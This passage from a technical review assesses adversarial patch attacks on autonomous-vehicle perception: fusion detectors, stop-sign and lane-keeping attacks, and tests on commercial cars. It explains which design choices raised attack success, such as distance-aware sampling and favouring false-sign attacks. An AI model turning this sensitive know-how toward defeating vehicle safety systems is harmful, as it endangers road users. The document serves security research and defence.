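| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
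| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patches on the vehicle worked against every detector. Across the six fusion detectors, the vehicle's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3. This is strong evidence against the idea that one uncorrupted sensor is enough. DeepInteraction's LiDAR-only version detects objects almost as well as the full system, so the LiDAR data probably contained enough information to detect the vehicle. The full system still gave the vehicle a score of only 0.110.

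The road patches worked only on the two BEVFusion detectors. On BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the patch didn't cover them. DeepInteraction was unaffected.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image backbone. Both BEVFusion detectors use a Swin transformer, so a patch on the road can influence how the network processes a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the others use ResNet, a convolutional network that relies more on nearby pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet backbone, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. They recommend this change as a defence, but they report only the new sensitivity map, not the results of attacking the retrained model. The change also wouldn't stop patches on the object itself, since those worked on both kinds of backbone.

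Neither DeepInteraction nor BEVFusion-MIT is safer in every respect. When Cui and colleagues altered the traffic cone only in the camera data, the change affected DeepInteraction far more than BEVFusion-MIT. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, BEVFusion-MIT also had the smallest relative drop for a patched vehicle, at 69%. DeepInteraction therefore resists patches on the road but depends heavily on how the object itself looks. BEVFusion-MIT is more vulnerable to patches on the road but depends less on the object's appearance.

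The patches had a limited range. In a simulator, the smallest of three patches lowered DeepInteraction's score for a vehicle by 79% at 5 m but only 4% at 15 m, while the largest still lowered it by 78% at 15 m. The road patch reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 m and by 0.3% at 10 m. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the patch covered too few pixels at 10 m. But a patch on the road would cover only about a quarter fewer pixels at 10 m than at 9 m, so something else probably contributed.

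The physical test was partly simulated. The researchers printed a road patch, photographed three people near it with a phone, and replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other pedestrians had stood in similar places. The people's average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Reusing the LiDAR data is reasonable because a flat print barely changes a point cloud, but no vehicle recorded the scene with both sensors.

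None of these white-box tests included a plain patch for comparison. The results also don't apply directly to Apollo or Autoware, which detect objects with each sensor separately and then merge the detections. If such a system accepts an object that either sensor detects, a patch that fools only the camera won't hide a car from it.

### Cameras with radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. The researchers disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data. They altered the camera images with seven kinds of blur and a distortion that imitates an extra lens. For the radar, they gave the points false distances, added false points or removed real ones.

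These tests show what happens when one sensor becomes unreliable. The disturbances are not adversarial patches, because nobody optimised them against the detectors. A blurred image loses information but contains no pattern designed to mislead. The table gives the largest effect on each system, which for the distance estimators is how many times larger the average error became.

| System | Measure | Camera disturbed | Radar disturbed |
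| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADIANT | mAP | 26% lower | 4% lower |
| CRN | mAP | 25% lower | 8% lower |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | 3.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | 5.3 times | 1.1 times |
| DORN | Distance error | 4.5 times | 1.2 times |

Blur and missing radar points have no common scale, so the comparison isn't quite even. The strongest blurs destroyed nearly all the detail in an image, while the most severe removal test left 30% of the radar points in place. Still, the systems clearly depended more on the camera, since even the mildest vertical blur lowered RADIANT's mAP by 20%.

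The figures for object detection probably understate that dependence. Zhou and colleagues disturbed only the front camera of the six on the car that recorded the data. At the strongest setting, RADIANT's mAP was between 0.270 and 0.272 under seven of the eight camera disturbances. The most likely explanation is that the system had lost nearly everything the front camera contributed, and the remaining score came from the other views. If so, the undisturbed radar recovered very little of what the front camera missed.

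Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these systems use radar. Radar points are sparse and noisy, so the detectors usually propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match. This filter discards most false radar points, which is why attacks on the radar did so little damage. But it also discards genuine radar points from objects the camera has missed, so the radar does not serve as a backup for the camera.

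A system can also depend too much on its LiDAR. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that the camera-LiDAR methods of the time could fail when the LiDAR malfunctioned, even though the camera still worked. A second sensor provides a backup only if the system can work with either one alone.

### Which sensor to trust

When two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A system could measure the disagreement between a camera and a radar as

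$e = \dfrac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}$

where $d_c$ and $d_r$ are their estimates of an object's distance and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are the uncertainties. (Zhou and colleagues, who propose this measure, add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the camera estimates 20 m with an uncertainty of 2 m, and the radar estimates 30 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, then $e$ is 10/2.5 = 4. That is a clear conflict, but $e$ is 4 whether the camera or the radar is wrong.

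The networks' stated uncertainties don't show which sensor to trust, because an attacked network can be confident and wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, predicting the current scene from earlier frames and trusting the sensor that fits the prediction better. This should help when a sensor fails suddenly, but a printed object may fool the camera from the moment it comes into view. The earlier frames would then contain the same error, and the wrong sensor could fit the prediction better.

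Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which studied how mirrors mislead LiDAR, gives the example of a real obstacle in dim light that the LiDAR detects and the camera misses. A simple consistency check might discard the obstacle as false. A reflective road sign can cause the opposite conflict because it stands out to the camera but returns few LiDAR points. A strict check would therefore raise false alarms in ordinary driving, and loosening it would let some attacks through.

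Checks of this kind force an attacker to make the sensors agree, which is harder than fooling one of them. But agreement doesn't prove that an object is real. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated a false object that appeared at the same place in the camera and LiDAR data, so each sensor's data supported the other's error.

### How much fusion raises the attacker's cost

Fusion may make attacks harder, even if it doesn't stop them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared fused and single-sensor versions of one detector, YOLOv4. The fused versions were more accurate on unaltered data, scoring 0.361 and 0.350 mAP, compared with 0.322 for the camera-only version and 0.238 for the LiDAR-only version. They also usually withstood attacks better when only one sensor was attacked.

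The advantage against camera attacks was largest when the attacker could alter the whole image, which no roadside object can do. It was smaller when the attacker could alter only the cars in the image, which is closer to what a printed patch does. Training a fused detector to resist attacks on one sensor tended to make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a camera-only detector, BEVFormer. The patch on the vehicle lowered its score by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the six fusion detectors. Fusion made some difference, but the average score was below the detection threshold in every case.

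More recent tests by Cui and colleagues suggest that how much harder fusion makes an attack depends heavily on the detector. They tried to hide a simulated traffic cone by changing only its colours. BEVFormer missed the cone in 85% of placements, although no colour value changed by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. They allowed changes of up to 0.40 for the two fusion detectors, but BEVFusion-MIT missed the cone in only 23% of placements. Raising that to 81% required changing the cone's shape as well, which is more work for an attacker, who would have to make a specially shaped object instead of printing a pattern. DeepInteraction, however, missed the cone in every placement with the colour change alone. Cui and colleagues don't report whether a smaller change would have been enough, so fusion may have given DeepInteraction no protection.

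*Unity is Strength?* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones, and tests them against five types of attack on LiDAR and six on cameras. It concentrates on interference with the sensors themselves, which a printed object doesn't involve.

It is harder to estimate how much fusion hinders an attacker who doesn't know the system. Cheng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both designed their attacks with full access to the target. A more realistic test would be to design a patch on an ordinary camera detector and try it on a fusion system with unknown internals. The camera part of that system may use different features from the original detector, and if this weakens the patch, the LiDAR may compensate for the remaining error. Fusion could therefore protect much better against a transferred patch than these white-box results suggest, but none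 of these studies tested that.

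## Does a missed detection change how a vehicle drives?

Nearly all the success rates so far count frames in which a detector missed an object. But a car acts on a list of objects tracked across frames, and it has to brake early enough to stop. A pattern can therefore hide a sign in most frames without changing how the car drives. Few researchers have checked whether attacks affect the driving. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars, and only about a quarter of the evaluations covered the driving as well as the model. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%.

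### What the tracker and the brakes need

Wang, Luo and colleagues report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that Apollo's tracker adds an object after 4 consecutive detections and drops it after 6 consecutive misses. Shen and colleagues used a tracker from the research literature that also needs 4 detections but drops an object only after 40 misses, or 2 seconds at 20 frames per second. Between detections, a tracker predicts where the object should be. It may also reject new boxes that don't fit its prediction, as *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) points out, so a detection error doesn't always reach the planner.

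A system that remembers detections over many frames is hard to defeat. If an attack hides a sign in 98% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all of 40 given frames is $0.98^{40}$, or 45%.

The sign also has to disappear in time. A car moving at speed $v$ that decelerates at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Suppose the tracker drops a sign after $R$ misses in a row and the camera records $F$ frames per second. To erase the sign before braking begins, the pattern has to start an unbroken run of misses at a distance of at least

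$D = \dfrac{v^2}{2a} + \dfrac{vR}{F}$

With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s² and 20 frames per second, this gives:

| Speed | Braking distance | Misses must start by, if 6 erase the sign | Misses must start by, if 40 erase the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mph | 3 m | 4 m | 12 m |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 14 m | 30 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 30 m | 53 m |

Some detectors can't find even a clean stop sign at 53 m. An attacker targeting a fast car therefore has to keep the sign from being added to the list, by stopping the detector from finding it 4 times in a row until the car is too close to stop in time.

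Driving is also a *closed loop*, because each action changes what the camera sees next. A car that slows down for a sign gets more frames of it, so the detector has more chances to recognize it. But *AD²* (2026) warns that errors can also cascade through this loop, and notes that few researchers have tested for this. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that tracking and motion prediction can amplify a detection error, though only if the attack is precise and continuous.

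### An attack that worked only at 10 mph

Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in nine combinations of light and weather. They ran a complete chain of detector, tracker, planner and controller, and counted a violation whenever the car passed the stop line. Only one attack, *ShapeShifter*, caused any violations, and only at 10 mph.

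The frame-level results did not predict this. In one set of conditions, *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in 91.3% of frames within 10 m at 10 mph, and the car never stopped. At 15 mph it hid the sign in 99.8% of those frames, yet the car stopped every time. Shen and colleagues explain that a slower car records more frames in the zone where the attack works, so the misses can last long enough to erase the sign. This is consistent with the formula above, which requires the run of misses to start at about 12 m for a car at 10 mph but at about 20 m for one at 15 mph. The pattern was less reliable at the longer distance.

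The timing of a run of missed frames matters as well as its length. At 10 mph, the other two attacks also produced a run of 50 missed frames, more than the tracker's limit, but caused no violation, presumably because the run came too late.

### Real detection rates in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues measured detection outdoors because a detector may respond differently to a simulated stop sign than to a real one. They printed full-size adversarial signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and calculated the detection rate in each from at least 400 frames. In the simulator, they generated detections from the stop sign's true position and randomly deleted each one with a probability equal to the miss rate measured in that distance band.

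They tested RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They had to rebuild RP2 and FTE because neither team had released its code. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames under the original test conditions, close to the published 63.5%. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found the sign from the driving lane.

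| Distance | YOLO v2, clean | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v3, clean | YOLO v3, SIB | YOLO v5, clean | YOLO v5, FTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |

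Averaged over all nine bands, RP2 hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, the highest rate of any attack. The others ranged from 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN to 53.3% for FTE on YOLO v3. None of them caused a single violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten drives at each speed.

Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign was 66.4%, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points to that 71.2%. In five of the nine bands, YOLO v2 never found the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

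The result of zero violations also calls for caution, because Wang and colleagues claim it only for cases in which the car handled a clean sign well. That seems to exclude YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, since their later comparison omits these cases.

### Seven frames at 30 mph

Wang and colleagues use SIB on YOLO v3 to explain the result. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car needs about 15 m to stop if it brakes hard. It covers the stretch from 20 to 15 m in 5/13.4 = 0.37 seconds, or 7 frames at 20 per second. The detector finds the sign in 90.4% of frames there and misses it in 9.6%. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing all 7 is

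$0.096^7 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8}$

or about 7.5 in 100 million.

But the misses are probably not independent. The car moves only 0.67 m between frames, so the sign's size, angle and lighting hardly change, and whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. In the extreme case, the detector would miss every frame on 9.6% of approaches and none on the rest, so the chance of missing all 7 would be 9.6%, more than a million times higher than if frames were independent. The *ShapeShifter* test shows that misses can cluster strongly. The attack caused 50 misses in a row, but at a miss rate of 91.3%, a given run of 50 independent frames would all be misses only about 1% of the time.

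Under Apollo's rule, the tracker needs 4 detections in a row to add a new sign to the list. The chance of such a run within the 7 frames is about 86%, again assuming independence. Counting detections from beyond 20 m raises the chance to roughly 90%. A car that relied on this rule would recognise the sign too late on about one approach in ten, and a set of ten simulated drives would still show no violations about a third of the time. Clustering could help the car, because it makes runs of detections more likely as well as runs of misses.

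Wang and colleagues' simulator deleted each detection independently, so it couldn't reproduce either effect. Their results are good evidence that frame-level rates greatly overstate the danger of these signs, but ten drives can't show that the danger is zero.

### Redesigning the attack around the car

According to Wang and colleagues, the older attacks failed because their designers considered only the detector. EOT averages over a range of sign sizes, and earlier designers sampled sizes uniformly from a range they had chosen without reference to the car. But a car driving at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's width in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. With the focal length and sign width used earlier, the car drives almost 1 m while the sign grows from 30 to 31 pixels,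 but only 0.11 m while it grows from 90 to 91.

The distance at which the attack hides the sign also matters. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, hiding the sign hardly changes the outcome, and beyond the detector's range, the sign would be missed anyway. Wang and colleagues' redesigned attack, SysAdv, therefore samples only sizes that correspond to distances between those two limits, each size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$. Each cell of the table gives the number of violations in ten simulated drives.

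| Attack and detector | Speed | Original design | Redesigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Correcting only the size distribution raised them by 20 points, and correcting only the range raised them by 28. The 10% result also needed a smoothness penalty. RP2's average success per frame rose from 71.2% to 87.8%, much less than its violations did, because most of the improvement came at the distances where the car had to decide.

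Higher speeds help SysAdv, whereas *ShapeShifter* needed a slow car. *ShapeShifter* erased a sign that the car was already tracking, which takes a long run of close-range misses. SysAdv mainly stops the car from tracking the sign in time. A faster car has to start tracking the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

These results are for hard braking at 6 m/s². When Wang and colleagues reduced the braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, violations occurred under the original FTE attack in 20% of drives with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. But with gentler braking, the car has to start slowing about 36 m from the sign, where YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. Without violation rates for a clean sign under these settings, we can't tell how many violations the attack caused. Wang and colleagues also had full knowledge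 of the detectors and didn't test a real self-driving car.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a SysAdv patch in another simulator while evaluating a defence. Their car begins to stop once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, an undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed over half, even after the researchers moved the patch's lightness 60% of the way towards that of its surroundings.

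Their outdoor test with a printed patch is less alarming. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 m away, then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. A car at 40 km/h takes 0.72 seconds to cover the first 8 m, or 14 frames at 20 per second, so it would have confirmed the sign well before the patch began to work. The missed stops in the simulator presumably depend on a view in which the patch takes effect earlier. Some cars on sale also use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car passes it and makes late misses even less useful to an attacker.

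### Lane-keeping reacts to every frame

A stop sign requires one decision, and detecting the sign in a few frames can be enough to make it. Lane-keeping adjusts the steering continuously, so an error immediately starts to move the car, though very slightly. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied this in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars. Its network finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a controller steers along the middle of the detected lane. Sato and colleagues designed road patches that look like dirty repairs and make the detected lane bend to one side.

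The steering angle can change only slightly in each control step, so one bad frame moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm. But if the errors continue in the same direction, the steering angle keeps growing and the sideways shift grows roughly with the cube of time, so twice as many bad frames move the car about eight times as far.

As the car drifts, its camera sees the patch from a new position, which ordinary EOT doesn't account for, so Sato and colleagues simulated the car's movement while designing the patch. They tested it on 40 recorded stretches of road, with one trial steering the car left and one steering it right on each. With the default design, the simulated car left its lane in all 80 trials, after 0.89 seconds on average, which is less than the roughly 2.5 seconds drivers typically take to react to a hazard.

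Simpler attacks did much worse. The figures are the share of simulated drives in which the car left its lane in time.

| Attack | Smallest area tested | Largest area tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch designed with the car's movement | 66.3% | 100% |
| Patch designed with EOT on a single frame | 0% | 50.0% |
| Straight painted line | 2.5% | 53.8% |

On a printed miniature road, the patch made openpilot request a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the designed 23.4 degrees. In a separate test, the researchers ran a Toyota Camry on a rarely used road and fed the error from a simulated attack into openpilot's lane detection. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 runs with the error and in none of the 10 without it. Automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

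Nobody drove a real car over a printed patch, so these results don't measure how often the whole attack would succeed. They also come from a single product, and the researchers had full knowledge of it. The same laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, worked on this study and both of the earlier stop-sign studies, and other laboratories have not yet repeated much of the work.

### What the driver and the brakes can recover

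Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added emergency braking and a simulated driver to a newer version of openpilot. They simulated attacks without patches, by changing the software's estimates of the distance to the car ahead and of the road's curvature by amounts taken from earlier attack studies. The experiment therefore measures what happens after an attack succeeds, but not how often attacks succeed.

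Without any safety measures, every attacked run ended in an accident. Openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs with no attack, 10 of them when the car ahead stopped suddenly. The table shows the share of accidents that each measure prevented on its own.

| Measure | Error in distance to the car ahead | Error in steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% |
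| Emergency braking with the corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% |
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| Driver who reacts in 1 second | 53.3% | 77.5% |

Emergency braking works well against a false distance if it has an independent sensor. It isn't designed to keep a car in its lane, and it prevented some lane-departure accidents only because the car happened to be approaching another car. The measures can also conflict. When Chen and colleagues corrupted both estimates, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding emergency braking and a check on unsafe commands lowered this to about 50%. They attribute the drop to the braking, which overrode the driver's steering.

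### Would an attacker just remove the sign?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that the adversarial stop sign is an unconvincing threat. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works at every distance and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with missing signs, and one that can do so safely should also cope with a sign it fails to detect.

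The results from Wang and colleagues strengthen this argument, because an effective pattern has to account for the target car's detector and braking distance, while a bag works on every car.

One reply is that people notice a missing sign and may report it, whereas a sign they can still read may stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and usable for longer, but they see this as helpful to the attacker rather than necessary. The choice also depends on what the attacker wants. Removing the sign endangers everyone at the junction, which suits someone who just wants a crash, but someone who wants to discredit a carmaker might prefer an adversarial sign because it affects only cars with vulnerable software.

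The argument is weaker for other targets. A map can show where a stop sign should be, but not where pedestrians are. When Wang and colleagues digitally applied an existing adversarial T-shirt design to footage of pedestrians, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of drives on average. After they redesigned the pattern, the rate rose to 82%. They give no collision rate for ordinary clothes, so weak detectors may account for some of these collisions. There also seems to be little reason for anyone to wear such a shirt in front of a car, but the same principle could hide a parked vehicle or an obstacle.

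In lane-keeping, a crude painted line worked less well than the designed patch. At the largest size, the line drew the car out of its lane about half as often as the patch did, and at the smallest size it hardly ever worked.

Ignoring an apparent obstacle is riskier than missing a sign, because the obstacle might be real and hitting it could be fatal. A false obstacle can therefore make a car brake hard or leave it stuck. But an attacker could also do this with a real obstacle, or with a flat photograph of a vehicle, which fooled one detector almost as often as the designed AdvRoad posters did. The posters' main advantage was that they looked like part of the road, so human drivers would have less reason to stop and remove them.

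## Do laboratory patterns fool cars on sale?

Most tests so far have used research software that anyone can download and study, and only a few teams have tried attacks on real products. The sign-reading software in an ordinary new car is secret, so an attack on it depends on black-box transfer. The car may also apply its own rules before acting on a detection.

### Thirty combinations, two successes

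Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the broadest test. The team is partly based in the University of California, Irvine, laboratory that produced the simulated stop-sign drives. They tested four car models from 2023 or 2024 that recognise road signs and show them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they published a list of five models, including one they hadn't tested. They estimate that their test covers at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

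The researchers chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these were the only ones that had already transferred to unknown models as printed objects. They were therefore probably the published attacks most likely to work on a commercial car. The researchers rebuilt each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and for 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. The 30 combinations they tested would correspond to five sign-reading functions across the four cars, which suggests that not every car reads both signs.

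Each trial was one drive past the sign at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon, and the researchers ran three trials for each combination. The attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's stop-sign function. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to research models.

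Part of the gap between those two averages comes from a change of unit rather than any special strength of commercial detectors. The original papers mostly report results per frame, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

The tests did produce two successes, and Wang and colleagues conclude that some functions in top-selling cars are more vulnerable to transferred patterns than the research models are. But a success on one car is weak evidence that the pattern will work on another. The original FTE paper reported fooling a commercial car, and that result didn't generalise to the cars in this test.

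### Cars that remember signs

The trackers in the simulated drives dropped an object after a set number of missed frames, 40 at most. Wang and colleagues showed a stop sign to each of four commercial cars for one second, then hid it and waited for 60 seconds. Three of the cars were still displaying the sign after that wait, which at 20 frames per second is 1,200 frames without a detection.

They call this design *spatial memorization*. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it no longer needs to react, for example because it has passed that position. This helps in ordinary traffic, where a lorry can block the sign or the sign can leave the image before the car reaches it.

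If a car keeps detected signs in memory, a hiding attack can't succeed by making a sign disappear after the car has detected it, as the *ShapeShifter* sign did in simulation. The pattern has to work from the moment the sign is large enough to detect until the car passes it.

Memory helps an appearing attack because a car that accepts a false sign even once keeps it in memory after the pattern has stopped working.

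### From frames to drives

Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose the car could detect the sign over a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign. The approach then contains

$m = \dfrac{d}{vt}$

segments, each of which gives the car one chance to store the sign. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the attack succeeds in segment $i$. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, and an appearing attack needs only one. If the segments are independent, the probabilities for a whole drive are

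$P_{hide} = \prod_i x_i \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - x_i)$

When $x$ is the same in every segment, these become $x^m$ and $1-(1-x)^m$. With five segments:

| Success in each segment | Hiding succeeds on the drive | Appearing succeeds on the drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

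At 50% per segment, a false sign almost always gets through and a real sign almost never stays hidden.

The gap widens when an attack's success rate varies between segments of the drive. Wang and colleagues give an example with two segments, in which the attack never works in the first and always works in the second. The average is 50% for both kinds of attack, but over the whole drive a hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time and an appearing attack 100%. If the attack had worked half the time in each segment, the figures would have been 25% and 75%. For a given average, a hiding attack does best, and an appearing attack worst, when the rates are equal across segments. They rarely are, since printed patterns usually weaken with distance.

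The researchers then recalculated published white-box success rates for hiding attacks. One fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, another from 87.1% to 45.1% and a third from 47.5% to 5.2%. The simple formula gives roughly these drops for four to six equal segments. For hiding attacks transferred to other research models, the recalculated success rate was about 13%.

The new measure can also change which attack looks better. For one pair of attacks from the same paper, hiding looked easier than appearing under the old frame-level rates but harder under the new ones. One design improvement raised frame-level success by more than 20 percentage points but drive-level success by only about 1 point. The table shows how this can happen, since raising success per segment from 20% to 40% raises success at hiding over five segments from 0.03% to 1.0%.

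Carmakers face a trade-off similar to the one in combining sensors. A car that needs more time to store a sign has fewer segments ($m$) in each approach. At 50% success per segment, reducing $m$ from 6 to 3 lowers the success rate of appearing attacks from 98.4% to 87.5% but raises that of hiding attacks from 1.6% to 12.5%.

### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be one major reason the attacks did so badly on commercial cars, but their results don't fit this explanation very well. The one car without spatial memorization resisted every attack, and the car that two patterns fooled has it. Four cars are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but something other than spatial memorization must have protected the car without it.

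Several things could explain this result. Commercial detectors may have learned different features than the two surrogates did. They probably saw far more photographs of signs in training, including dirty and damaged ones. The cars' cameras and image processing also differ from anything the designers simulated. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks, so some patterns may have been weaker than the originals, although the same laboratory's earlier version of RP2 came close to its published success rate. Testing a pattern known to fool a car's detector in a given share of frames would separate these causes, but the cars do not expose their detectors' frame-by-frame outputs.

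Three drives per combination is also very few. An attack that works on half of all drives would fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time, and one that works on a fifth of drives would do so about half the time. Some of the 28 patterns that failed may therefore have a modest success rate. The failures are more convincing together, because if all 28 patterns had worked on a fifth of drives, the chance of seeing no success in 84 drives would be less than one in 100 million.

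The low speed gave the cars more chances to detect the sign. Suppose a car can detect the sign over 30 m and needs 0.6 seconds to store it. The approach then contains 5 segments of 0.6 seconds at 22 mph (10 m/s), but about 22 at 5 mph. A pattern that succeeds in 90% of segments would hide the sign on 59% of drives at the higher speed and 10% at the lower. The test is little evidence of how these patterns would do at ordinary road speeds, where a car also has to recognise a sign earlier for it to be useful.

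By the same reasoning, the two successes at 5 mph are impressive. If the 22 segments were independent, a pattern would have to succeed in about 99.5% of segments to hide a sign through all 22 on 90% of drives. Either those patterns worked almost perfectly on that car, or the segments weren't independent.

The segments probably weren't independent, for the same reason that neighbouring frames aren't. If a pattern works either in all five segments or in none, a 50% rate per segment gives a 50% rate for the whole drive, for both hiding and appearing attacks. Real rates should fall between 50% and the table's figures of 3.1% and 96.9%. The gap between the two kinds of attack is real, but the formula gives its maximum size for segments with equal rates.

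A frame-level rate can be used as $x$ only if the frames within a segment succeed or fail together. Suppose a car stores a sign after 10 detections in a row, and a pattern hides the sign in a random half of frames. The misses would interrupt nearly every run, so in 50 frames the car would store the sign only about 2% of the time. With $x$ set to 50%, the formula would predict that the car stores it on 96.9% of drives. Nobody outside the companies knows which rule the cars use, so the recalculated figures are more useful as a warning about frame-level rates than as predictions for any particular car.

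Finally, the dashboard display is only an indirect guide to what the car would do. Many cars show the recognised sign to the driver but don't act on it, and a driver who sees the stop sign will stop whatever the display shows.

### False signs on two production cars

If the formulas are right, appearing attacks should do much better on commercial cars. Ma and colleagues tested this on cars from two leading brands, which they don't name, using DiffSign, their method for making pictures that detectors mistake for road signs. They made a false 5 km/h speed-limit sign for one vehicle and a false "Children Crossing" sign for another. They drove past each sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays.

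The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of drives, which is consistent with 29 successes in 30. After each drive, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one false detection would not be counted several times.

In Ma and colleagues' other outdoor tests, a research detector reported the false stop sign in only 47.8% of frames at night, mainly because it failed at longer distances. They calculate that a system with spatial memorization would still accept the sign every time, because reliable detection in one part of the approach is enough.

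The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the prediction but isn't a clean test of it, because the cars, signs and design methods all differed. DiffSign also transfers unusually well. In digital tests, pictures designed on YOLO v5 succeeded on 82.7% of images, averaged over eight detectors. The appearing version of SIB had a success rate of 98.6% on its own surrogate but between 0.5% and 20.4% on the other seven. Better transfer could account for much of DiffSign's success on the cars, whether or not memory played a part. Two of the DiffSign researchers also worked on the memorization study, so no independent team has confirmed the pattern yet. The best comparison would test a hiding pattern and an appearing pattern, both made with the same method, on the same car.

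A car that shows a false sign on its dashboard won't necessarily act on it. DiffSign made a simulated car stop every time, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether either production car would slow down for the 5 km/h limit.

### Lane markings and a Tesla

Some earlier demonstrations did change how a car moved. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), China's Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. The team had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed it images and read its neural networks' scores, which an outside attacker would not have had.

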